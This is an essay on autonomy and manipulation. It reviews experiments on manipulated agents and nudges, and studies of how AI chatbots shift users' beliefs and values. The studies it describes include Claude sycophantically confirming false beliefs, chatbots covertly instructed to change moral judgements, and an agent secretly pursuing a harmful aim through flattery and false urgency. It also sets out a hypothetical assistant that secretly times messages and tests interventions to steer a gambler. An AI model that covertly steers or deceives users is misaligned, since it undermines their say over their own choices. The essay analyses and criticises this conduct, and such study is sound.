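| It is a human being, who acts by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| The human being acts on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| He foresees what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| He intends the second person to do it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He brings it about by bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

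The figures are comparable only within a row, because the second person intends the death in the last three rows but not in the first three. The differences in the first three rows may be due to chance. Intentions had a modest effect, and bypassing had a much larger one.

In the last row, the tourist is a murderer in both versions. In the version without bypassing, he drops a nut, knowing that the businessman would sooner kill Cedric than be scalded, and in the version with bypassing, he uses the pill. With bypassing, the rating for free will by itself fell from 5.23 to 2.78, while the rating for moral responsibility fell from 5.48 to 3.58. The larger drop in free will fits John Fischer's suggestion that a manipulated person can lose autonomy and still be responsible, though participants rated free will, not autonomy.

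Murray and Lombrozo also tested for the reverse effect and found, in several experiments, that the tourist's score fell when the businessman intended the death. The businessman acted second, so he can't have taken away any of the tourist's freedom. People were presumably dividing responsibility between two guilty men. Except in the two experiments that included bypassing, the tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's score no more than the businessman's intentions lowered the tourist's.

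Phillips and Shaw had tested a similar idea and rejected it, because people's judgments of how badly the first party had behaved didn't explain why they blamed the second party less. The two papers are hard to reconcile on this point, but the reverse effect is a good reason not to treat every drop in blame as a loss to the person blamed. Bypassing is the only feature in the table that looks like something the tourist did to the businessman's freedom.

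It is less clear what people thought the pill had done. They may have believed that the businessman's decision no longer mattered. But in the story he wants to kill Cedric and jumps up for that reason, so the pill bypasses the way he would normally come to want something. The experiment can't separate these two readings, because nobody asked participants whether his decision had made a difference.

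### Whether the act was his own

Another possibility is that people care whether the manipulated person acted on his own values. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks calmly about his desires and values, kills Mrs White, and afterwards "wholeheartedly endorses" what he did. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had secretly raised Bill from infancy to kill her. The rest read that another family had adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that Bill had come to hate Mrs White by chance. Of those who read the first version, 36 percent agreed that Bill had killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 percent of those who read the second.

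Sripada also asked whether Bill had been kept in ignorance and whether the killing reflected who he was "deep down inside". Answers to these questions statistically accounted for 82 percent of the effect of Dr Z's plan. Sripada concluded that people call Bill unfree because they think the indoctrination damaged his capacities, not because they think he lacked ultimate control over what he became.

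The wording may have helped to produce this result. One statement about Bill's deep self read that he "killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and people could agree with that simply because they thought Dr. Z was behind the killing. In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson removed such phrases and repeated the study, analysing answers from 301 people. This time, 43 percent of the effect remained after controlling for ignorance and the deep self. The models that best fitted his data also reversed the order. People seemed to decide first that Bill wasn't free, and then that the killing didn't reflect his deep self.

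Björnsson reads this as a sign that ordinary people lean towards incompatibilism. I don't think it shows that much. Like Alfred Mele, someone might object to how Bill got his values without thinking that all outside causes rule out freedom. In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) report three experiments in which a substantial number of people denied responsibility to agents who had been manipulated in the past. They conclude that ordinary thinking about responsibility is to some extent historical.

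Björnsson's participants also supported the no-loss claim far more than Sripada's did. On a combined measure of free will, responsibility and deserved punishment, the indoctrinated Bill scored 5.1 out of 7, well above the midpoint, compared with 6.6 without indoctrination. Björnsson suspects that the two studies differed partly because he first asked everyone whether Bill thought clearly before the killing, and excluded those who answered no. If one extra question can change the results this much, it would be unwise to base conclusions on the exact percentages.

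### What a verdict on a story is worth

These studies are good evidence about how people use words like "free" and "responsible", but they can't show that people use them correctly. If nine in ten people said that Frankfurt's unwilling addict was free, Frankfurt would learn something about how English speakers use the word, and perhaps that he needed to explain his view more clearly. He could still be right about what self-government is.

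Ordinary judgements matter more when an argument relies on them, as Derk Pereboom's does when it starts from Professor Plum and the neuroscientists. If people excuse Plum because of the bypassing, which ordinary causes don't involve, Pereboom can't extend the excuse to ordinary causes. Murray and Lombrozo make this point, citing a study by Feltz in which people judged Plum differently in each of Pereboom's four cases. Feltz also found that people treated a brain tumour as less of an excuse than a manipulator. Florian Cova argues similarly about Mele's designed agents in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*.

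The no-loss claim doesn't rest on people's reactions to a story, so these results don't refute it. But its defenders can't present it as common sense, because most people don't treat all outside causes as equivalent. People also don't think that every plot takes away a person's freedom, since the businessman still scored above the midpoint when the tourist had arranged everything except his reasoning.

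Applying any of this to Mara takes some care. The stories are about killings, and the question is usually how much to blame the killer, but nobody needs to blame Mara for placing a bet. The stories also tend to involve what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation, the radical reprogramming of most of a person's mental states, often by extraordinary means. A well-timed phone message is very different. People who call Bill unfree might not be bothered by version (b), in which the assistant secretly times its messages.

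### How free people feel

Studies of real influence avoid this problem because the participants make the choice themselves. *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy* (Jonas Wachner and colleagues, 2020) and *Experiencing default nudges* (Patrik Michaelsen and colleagues, 2021) tested defaults by telling only some participants about the default and asking participants how autonomous their choice had felt. On the whole, people who chose under a default felt about as autonomous as those who chose without one.

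This is useful evidence against the idea that defaults make people feel pushed around, but much weaker evidence that defaults don't reduce autonomy, because someone who doesn't know about a default has no reason to report a loss. The answers of people who did know are better evidence, but only about disclosed defaults, so a company that hides its methods can't use them to defend its defaults.

Averages can also hide a loss of felt freedom. Suppose a default raises the share of people who choose an option from 50 to 70 percent. Only 20 people in 100 chose differently because of it. If each of them felt one point less free on a seven-point scale and nobody else felt a difference, the average would drop by 0.2 points, which a small study could easily miss. Researchers can't look at those 20 people separately either, because they can't tell which people the default swayed.

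People may also misjudge how open they are to influences they don't notice. In three studies with 1,516 participants in total, Murray and Nadelhoffer (2023) described experiments in which unconscious cues had affected moral behaviour. Participants with a stronger sense of personal control found the results more surprising. Some of that surprise may have been reasonable, since several well-known findings like these have failed to replicate. Still, someone who generally feels in control may report that a particular choice was her own because of that general feeling, without having noticed anything about the choice itself.

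### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed how little people may notice when they don't get what they chose. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over a photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. It was the chosen photograph except on three of these trials, when the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other one.

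Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including swaps that they later said had seemed odd raised the figure to no more than about 26 percent. In the other cases, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact turned down, and some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The experiment undermines the participants' later explanations of their choices. It doesn't show anyone's choice being steered, because the original choices were their own. A person can give sincere, specific reasons for a choice even when those reasons can't have been why she made it. Choosing the prettier of two strangers has few consequences, though, and Mara would surely notice if somebody swapped her savings account for a bet.

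In a follow-up, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) let people choose between the same faces again. Those who had been handed the face they hadn't chosen became more likely to pick it. Being told they had chosen it, and perhaps hearing themselves defend it, seems to have partly created the preference they were explaining.

### Consent after the fact

Suppose the company tells Mara, after six months, that the assistant has been steering her away from betting, and she says she is glad. Her approval supports the assistant's defenders only to the extent that she would have been less likely to give it if the steering had gone against her values.

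Suppose she would approve of the steering with a probability of 0.9 if it fitted the values she had at the start, and 0.3 if it didn't and the assistant had changed only her betting. Someone who was 50 percent confident that it fitted should become 75 percent confident after hearing her approve, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But suppose the assistant also spent those months shaping what she thinks about betting and about the assistant, so that she would approve with a probability of 0.8 even if the steering had gone against her values. Her approval should then raise that person's confidence from 50 percent to only 53 percent (0.9 / 1.7).

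An objection would be more informative than approval. On the second set of figures, she would object with a probability of 0.2 if the steering went against her values and 0.1 if it didn't. So an objection is twice as likely in the first case, while approval is almost equally likely in both.

Most people already discount this sort of approval when they read about Bill, who fully endorses the killing he does. They may be influenced by what he endorses, and might judge differently if Dr Z had raised him to give to charity. But it would be a mistake to discount such approval completely. If nothing Mara said afterwards could count in the assistant's favour, then a friend who once hid her phone during a bad week could never learn that he had done the right thing.

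The company could easily get better evidence. It could ask her before the messages start, when they could not yet have affected her answer. It could also switch the assistant off for a few weeks and then ask her, though this would only help if the assistant's effect on her values faded. And it should tell her how the messages worked as well as what they achieved, because she may be pleased to have stopped betting but dismayed to learn that the assistant timed its messages for evenings when she was lonely.

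Even if her approval is perfectly good evidence, it can't do everything that consent does. If she agrees beforehand, she decides whether the steering happens. By approving afterwards, she may forgive the company, drop her complaint or allow the assistant to carry on, but she can't change the fact that she didn't have that choice during the six months.

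## How far AI systems now move choices and values

Companies that run AI assistants already collect approval after the fact, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with what had happened in users' conversations with Claude. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual when Claude risked giving them false beliefs, and when they left moral judgements or personal decisions to it.

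Conversations in which a user had actually adopted a false belief also received above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Users seem to give lower ratings once they notice that something went wrong, so a high rating is poor evidence that a conversation was free of problems.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

To find out how common these problems are, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code. A larger model graded the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe".

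They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so they mainly graded the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
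- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves it to Claude to say what is right or wrong, for example whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** she leaves personal decisions to Claude, for example by asking for the exact wording of a break-up message and sending it unchanged.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. Software development accounted for roughly 40 percent of use.

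Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user had adopted or strengthened a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, a user had done something because of Claude and then regretted it. At their illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily. The true rates may well be higher, since users who regret what they did don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

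The grades are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the larger model gave the same grade as a human 74 percent of the time and a grade within one level of the human's 96 percent of the time.

In most of these conversations, Claude wasn't trying to steer the user. It most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. When users left moral judgements to Claude, they had nearly always asked for a verdict, and they rarely disputed it.

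This makes the cases hard to judge from the rates alone. A person can hand over a decision autonomously, as patients often do with a doctor, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't a problem in itself. Someone who asks for help with an apology, and gets roughly what she would have written anyway, has lost very little. But some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives said afterwards that "it wasn't me", even though they had the final say over what they sent.

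Companies could make disempowering answers more common by training their AI systems on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train an assistant. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

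Moderate or severe potential became more common between October 2024 and November 2025 in conversations that users had rated, even within the riskiest topics. The cause is unclear. It may be a change in Claude, in the kind of people who leave ratings, or in how much they are willing to confide.

### What the user brought to the conversation

Many users were already confused, deluded or unhappy with their values when they started the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues had to decide what to attribute to Claude. They gave the grading model different instructions on this for beliefs than for values and actions.

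For values and actions, a case counts only if the user herself connects the problem to Claude. It doesn't count if she has been questioning her values lately, if her therapist changed her mind, or if she acted first and consulted Claude later. This sensibly avoids blaming an AI system for conflicts that already existed.

For beliefs, the instructions also count cases in which Claude deepens a distorted view that the user already held. If a man who believes he is under surveillance thanks Claude for confirming it and says he is now more certain, that is a case of reality distortion. It is now harder for him to find out that he is wrong, although a defender of the no-loss claim might say that Claude took nothing from him because his beliefs were already distorted. If he breaks with his family over the belief, the added certainty may have caused the break.

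The rule for values misses changes that users welcome. A case counts only if the user took up a value because of Claude, later regretted or disowned it, and said so in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues found no such cases in their main sample. But if Claude had changed a user's values so thoroughly that she was glad of the change, her case would not count, because the instructions list clarity or relief about a new view among the signs of legitimate development. Excluding her case may be right on a purely hierarchical account of autonomy, but on a historical account the answer depends on how she came to endorse her new values, as it did when the surgeon operated on Mara. The finding of no cases is therefore very little evidence about whether Claude changes what people value.

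### Arguing someone into a different moral judgement

An experiment can avoid this blind spot by measuring people's judgements before and after the influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 people, with an average age of about 23, at the University of Hong Kong.

Participants read eight short scenes, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each one, they rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and immediately rated the act again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. For the other four scenes, it chatted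 about neutral matters such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the scenes again.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgement | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| A more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The differences between the last two columns could easily be due to chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. The more striking result is that the shift lasted at all. Changes were less consistent in ratings of how much punishment the person in the scene deserved.

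The design has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed people back towards the middle of the scale. Suppose two people would both usually give the teacher a 5, but one happens to say 7 and the other 3. Two weeks later, both say 5. The chatbot would appear to have made one more lenient and the other stricter, even if it had changed nobody's mind. The neutral chats might not reveal this, because the averages for those scenes mix high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A more convincing design would choose the chatbot's direction at random, whatever rating people gave first.

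The experimenters also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, since people found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. This doesn't follow, because someone can know that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it. To find out whether participants knew, the experimenters would have had to ask them.

### Shifting values without meaning to

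*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied chatbots that, unlike the Hong Kong one, were instructed not to persuade. The study assigned 150 American adults to talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or promote any value. Another 50 read a fixed text, produced by the same three models, that went over the considerations in the dilemma.

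Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas from people who had asked for help online. The AI systems took part only in the second dilemma. In one of the three, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After writing their advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well each of 19 short descriptions of a person fitted them. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

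People who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than those who had read the fixed text. A shift of that size would take an average participant from the 50th percentile to between the 64th and the 70th. All three chatbots had similar effects. The difference had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

The chatbots may not have caused all of this change. Participants in the chatbot groups typed out their own thoughts, while the others only read, and just asking people to reflect on their values can change what they report. A third group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or wrote notes to themselves, would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of putting thoughts into words.

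A shift in priorities that fades within minutes can still matter if a person makes a lasting decision in that time, such as accepting a job. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option participants recommended, so they can't say whether the shift changed anybody's advice. They did find that the advice reused words and ideas from each participant's conversation.

The result suggests that an assistant may influence a choice even when it makes no recommendation, because it still has to select considerations and give some more space than others. In version (a), where Mara's assistant asks what she wants to do about her betting, the wording of the question could also make a difference. Asking still differs from secret steering because she can see the considerations, add her own and reject the ones that don't matter to her.

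### Compared with the influence of other people

None of these researchers compared an AI system with a person doing the same thing. Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than ordinary social influence, because in an earlier experiment people went along with others' opinions for no more than three days. But hearing what other people think is a much weaker influence than five minutes of argument about one's own answer, so a fair comparison would give a human persuader the same five minutes.

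Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), cited by Teng and colleagues, compared AI with humans more directly. In their experiment, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was more persuasive than human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about the people it was addressing. But the human debaters were strangers online, who probably have less influence than a sister or an old friend.

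Friends also take our side when we complain about a partner, and they call people toxic on little evidence. Nobody knows how many conversations between friends would count as severe under the rules that Sharma and colleagues used, so there is no human baseline for Claude's everyday conversations. Claude probably confirms the same suspicion more times in a row than most friends would, since many of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges and some to more than 200.

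A chatbot that moved people exactly as much as a skilled salesman does could still reduce their autonomy, because salesmen reduce it too. Comparing the two is more useful for deciding whether people need new protection. Most adults have learned to discount what salesmen tell them, but they may have had little practice doing so with a system that sounds like a helpful friend.

### Whether people get reasons

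The size of a change in someone's beliefs doesn't show whether an AI system gave her reasons or bypassed her reasoning. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If the chatbot did this by responding to the evidence they found convincing, they may have become better judges of those theories. But when Claude tells a frightened user that her suspicions are "CONFIRMED", it makes her more certain without giving her any further reason to be.

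The Hong Kong experiment is harder to classify. The chatbot discussed the scene openly, and participants could reply. But it argued for whichever side would move the participant in the required direction, so it could argue against the teacher with one student and for him with the next. On Klenk's account, which defines manipulation by carelessness about reasons, this is manipulation even if every argument was sound. It is less clear that the students lost autonomy, since someone who hears a good argument for leniency may be glad of it, regardless of why the chatbot used it.

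*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested showing people an AI's influence while it is happening. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI agent that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Partly hidden manipulation tactics include flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority. Some participants used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative messages, highlights the manipulative wording, and explains both the tactic and the incentive behind it.

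People who saw these disclosures shifted their beliefs towards the agent's aim 78 percent less than people who didn't. They also judged the advice more biased and the agent less ethical and less reliable.

This comes close to running Christman's early test of whether a person would have resisted an influence if she had paid attention to it. Most of the effect disappeared once people could see the influence. That is good evidence that the influence depended on people not understanding it, and therefore that those who used the ordinary chat window lost some autonomy.

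However, the disclosures revealed the agent's hidden incentives as well as its tactics. Hidden incentives are a good reason to discount everything an agent says, including any sound arguments, so the experiment can't show how much of the 78 percent came from general suspicion. And because both groups talked to a manipulative agent, it can't show whether the same labels would put people off honest advice.

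Earlier warnings have been less effective. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had told them about the bias in advance. Writers given a general warning still don't know which suggestion to distrust, whereas DISARM points to the specific sentence. Warnings may also be less effective for writing because people partly work out what they think from what they have written.

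Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues tested a first version on 12 people. Most ignored a detailed side panel but read the short labels under each message. One said the labels explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

DISARM adds an intervention to a conversation that already contained a strong influence. The labels seem to have helped people a good deal by revealing a fact about their situation that the agent was hiding. This suggests that adding another influence to an already influenced choice can affect people's autonomy.

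### Averages and individuals

All the effects in these experiments are averages, and a chatbot can shift the average while having very little power over any one person. Teng and colleagues measured how far each student moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Just after the conversations, the mean score was 0.087 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people varied, was 0.151. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 28 percent of students would have moved the opposite way, so the chatbot was far from being able to bring a given student to a given judgement.

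To measure control, an experimenter would have to try to push similar people in opposite directions. Suppose the chatbot talked only to people who had rated the teacher at 5, arguing for strictness with a random half and for leniency with the rest. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second ended up above 5, its steering power would be 0.30. In the actual study, the chatbot did pick its direction at random when a rating was exactly 5, but Teng and colleagues don't report those cases separately. The 2020 steering experiments come closer to testing control, although they used a simple game in which nobody had a reason to prefer either option.

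Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had no target, so they controlled nobody, but all three still moved people in the same direction. If several million people used such systems for advice, they might all lean a little towards personal ambition at the moment of choosing, without anyone having planned it. However, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike.

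The average effect can also be small even if a few people are much easier to move. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' sample addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Others consulted it before almost everything they did, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Whoever decided how Claude answered these users might be able to get them to choose many different options, which is what control requires. The transcripts don't show how far they would follow Claude, since it wasn't testing their obedience. But we can't infer anything about them from an average over software developers and university students.

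### Displacement and years of use

Mara's friends and the betting adverts already influence her, and an assistant could either add to their influence or replace it. This matters because opposing influences partly cancel out. If her sister tells her to stop betting and her best friend tells her not to worry, an assistant would add a third opinion. If she then stopped asking the other two, she might be under less influence in total but much more dependent on a single source.

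The experiments can't distinguish these cases because each studied a short conversation apart from the rest of a person's life. Sharma and colleagues come closest to distinguishing them. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved users who had some support, and Claude was filling the gaps. Some users dismissed their therapists or families as useless. But a single transcript can't show whether users were already isolated when they turned to Claude or whether using it made them more isolated.

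Nobody yet knows what years of use do, either. The longest follow-up in these experiments was 16 days. Whether small shifts build up depends on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. Let s be the shift from one conversation, and r the share of it that remains when the next begins. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

Repeated shifts of 0.4 points each, about the size of the shift Rahman and colleagues found, can add up if part of the earlier change remains when the next shift occurs. If nothing remains, the person is never more than 0.4 points from where she started. If half remains each time, the total approaches 0.8 points, and if three quarters remain, it approaches 1.6, a large change on a six-point scale.

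The two experiments suggest very different values of r. Almost nothing remained by the next task in Rahman and colleagues' study, while the whole shift seems to have remained after two weeks in Teng and colleagues' study. But the studies measured different things. A student may keep her changed verdict on one teacher with a ruler because she remembers the argument, without becoming more lenient about anything else. General priorities may soon return to normal because the rest of a person's life supports them. That support would weaken if the assistant displaced the person's other influences, so the effect of long use may depend on whether it does.

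A trial could settle some of this by randomly assigning people to use an assistant or go without one for a year, and recording their values and whom they asked for advice. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and for studies that follow people across many conversations. Such work gets harder the longer researchers wait, because people who avoid AI systems altogether will be increasingly unusual. If their friends ask a chatbot before giving them advice, even these people will no longer show what someone would choose without AI influence.

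## Four versions of one case judged from start to finish

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), an English Court of Appeal case, a problem gambler had sued Sky Betting and Gaming, saying that its cookies, its use of his personal data and its targeted marketing had led him to gamble more. The trial judge found that his consent was "insufficiently freely given", partly because of his "compromised autonomy". The Court of Appeal disagreed with her approach and sent the case back to the High Court. Under the data protection law that applied, a company must show that a customer clearly indicated agreement that was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These tests are all objective, and they don't depend on whether he was vulnerable or less able than most people to decide for himself.

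So a company can have legally valid consent from someone whose autonomy is impaired, and we can't tell from the boxes Mara ticked whether she lost any autonomy.

As before, Mara bets on six evenings in ten. Without the assistant, she would bet on five by the summer, though on reflection she wants to bet on two. Suppose that all four versions of the assistant bring her down to two, and that the betting app has learned to send her free bets when she is lonely, so a company partly engineered her habit. She still has some autonomy, because deciding at six o'clock not to bet often keeps her off the app.

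A good result could mean that Mara is better off, that she acts more by her own values, or that she has more say over what she does. A friend who steals her phone might achieve the first two while reducing her say. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that a person's life is better, other things being equal, when it is shaped by their own values and choices. If he is right, having more say is one way of being better off, but Mara can still gain money while losing say over what she does.

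The baseline is the same for all four versions: Mara with the app on her phone and no assistant.

| | (a) Shows her losses and asks | (b) Secret timing | (c) Secret testing | (d) Testing at her request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that find a loss | None | Relational, and historical if she would object to the timing | Historical, reasons-responsive and relational | None, if she can withdraw |
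| What explains the change | Her decision, with a new fact | Her decision and the timing | The assistant's adjustments | Her request and the adjustments |
| Influence or control | Influence | Influence | Close to control | Close to control, but she can end it |
| Manipulation | No, if the figures are fair | Yes, if hidden influence counts | Yes, on most definitions | Only on Klenk's definition |
| Better off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
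| Acts more by her own values | Yes | Yes, but partly because of the timing | Her behaviour fits them, but not because of her | Yes |
| More say | Slightly more | Slightly less | Much less | More over the year, less on some evenings |

### Showing Mara her losses

Mara loses no autonomy in version (a) and probably gains a little, because she has learned something relevant. This is the firmest of the four verdicts. Only Enoch's test of what explains a choice would imply a loss, and he adds a condition about reasoning that avoids this result.

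The verdict does depend on how the assistant presents the figures. If she lost £1,825 last year, it could instead say she lost £5 a day, which is equally true but less alarming. It could also leave out the month she won.

In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) discusses a similar choice in medicine. The British health service tells women that for every 200 who have breast screening, one avoids dying of breast cancer and three have treatment they didn't need. It declined to publish a graphic which also showed that, of the 12 women who survive after screening finds their cancer, 11 would have survived without screening. Bovens wonders whether officials feared that the graphic would put women off. He thinks it may sometimes be right to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". An assistant that hid Mara's winning month would be making the same kind of trade. It might leave her better off,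 but she would understand her own betting less well, so it would not increase her autonomy.

### Strengthening her own judgement

Version (a) is close to what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, call a boost, an intervention that improves people's competence to make their own choices. They contrast boosts with nudges that change behaviour but leave people's abilities as they were.

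One boost they describe taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in two separate drawers, and to move money between them only with a written IOU. Training in simple rules like this improved the owners' financial practices more than a standard accounting course did. Mara could similarly keep her betting money in a separate account, and she would then know at the end of each month what betting had cost her, whether or not she used an assistant.

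Showing Mara her losses from last year is a short-term boost, since it helps with one decision. Teaching her to keep count herself is a long-term boost, which suits a habit that a company helped to create. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that people will face choices arranged by companies, including many that no official warning or label will cover. If Mara learns to ask why a free bet arrived on a particular evening, she can ask the same about offers from the next app.

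Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing a nudge from a boost by looking at what happens when the intervention ends. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour persists. So the company could switch the assistant off in the autumn and see whether Mara returns to five evenings in ten.

This test shows whether the effect lasted, but not whether she gained autonomy. A surgeon who operated while she slept and removed her desire to bet would pass it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff themselves accept that a nudge repeated for long enough can leave a lasting routine, and say that the nudge has then become a boost.

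Their better argument is that a boost needs a person's active cooperation, so she has to know about it and can decline. They conclude that boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, especially nudges that bypass reflection. Sims and Müller reply that any distinction between nudges and boosts is either circular or not what makes the moral difference. Bovens agrees that such labels don't settle whether a policy is acceptable.

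The critics seem right about the labels. Behavioral Scientist's *The Real Opportunities for Empowering People through Behavioral Science* warns of "paternalistic boosting", in which a policymaker assumes that people will want to learn a skill. A nudge can be entirely the person's own idea. Version (a) respects Mara's autonomy, whatever it is called, because she can see what the assistant is doing and can ignore it.

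Boosts also have a practical limit. Bovens cites Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that interventions aimed at individuals tend to have modest effects and can draw attention away from changes to the system. A rule that stopped betting companies from timing offers for lonely evenings might do more for Mara than teaching her to spot them.

### Timing the messages in secret

In version (b), Mara's behaviour fits her values better than it did. But she has slightly less say, because she can't refuse or change a schedule she doesn't know about.

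Mills (2015), in *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*, gives the best argument for thinking that an assistant of this kind could increase her autonomy. He argues that a nudge does not threaten autonomy if it meets four conditions:

1. It serves ends that a competent person authentically holds.
2. She can easily avoid it.
3. It meets some form of publicity condition, for instance that the designer is willing and able to justify it to the people affected.
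4. It is transparent, both about the kind of nudge and about where she will meet it.

Mills thinks some nudges promote autonomy because they help people overcome unreflective motives. His examples are defaults that people can adjust, prompts to make a choice, and information selected to help people reach their own goals. A prompt might be a question about how the decision someone is about to make compares with those she usually makes.

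Riccardo Rebonato objects that if a nudge is effective, the right to opt out of it exists only in name. When inertia keeps nearly everyone in a default, their freedom to leave makes little difference. Mills answers that the problem arises only when a nudge works against what the person wants. If Mara wants to bet less, she has no reason to opt out of a reminder that helps her.

This is a good answer as long as the designer knows what she wants. Mark White doubts that designers can usually find this out, and thinks they end up substituting their own values. Mills suggests combining a philosophical account of authenticity with techniques that draw people's attention to their biases. A personal assistant can more easily find out by asking her, but in version (b) it never asks.

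Version (b) meets the first condition if the assistant has guessed Mara's values correctly. It only partly meets the second, since she can ignore a message but can't avoid the timing, and it fails the fourth. Mills also limits his argument to nudges that benefit other people, such as those that encourage organ donation, and deliberately excludes nudges meant for a person's own good. So even if version (b) met all four conditions, Mara could still complain that the assistant was treating her as unable to run her own life.

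A small change would remove most of these problems. The assistant could tell her that reminders before a match seem to help, and let her set the hours. The reminders would then be a default she can adjust, which would probably increase her autonomy.

As it stands, version (b) reduces her say a little and brings her behaviour closer to her values, so its overall effect on her autonomy is uncertain. A hierarchical philosopher would call it a gain because she acts more often on the desire she prefers, while a relational philosopher would call it a loss.

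Mara much more clearly has a complaint in version (b). Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, distinguish between hiding the intention to influence someone and hiding the means. The assistant hides both. They also list breaches of privacy as a separate reason why influence may be wrong. If the assistant used messages Mara wrote for other purposes to learn when she is lonely, she could object to that even if her autonomy had not changed.

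### Replacing a bad influence with a better one

In version (b), the app is still on Mara's phone, so two systems now influence her instead of one. She doesn't regain control over her choices just because they influence her in opposite directions. A defender of version (b) might argue that she gains by exchanging the app's strong, bad influence for the assistant's weaker, good one, but the assistant hasn't replaced the app.

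A better intervention would weaken the app's influence. For example, the assistant could hide the app's targeted offers, with Mara's agreement. We can add this case to the earlier invented comparison, in which we varied one evening in ten ways and asked how much her six o'clock decision mattered.

| | Bets after deciding to bet | Bets after deciding not to | Difference her decision makes |
|---|---|---|---|
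| App alone | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| App and secret timing, as in (b) | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| App and secret testing, as in (c) | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| App with its targeted offers hidden | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 |

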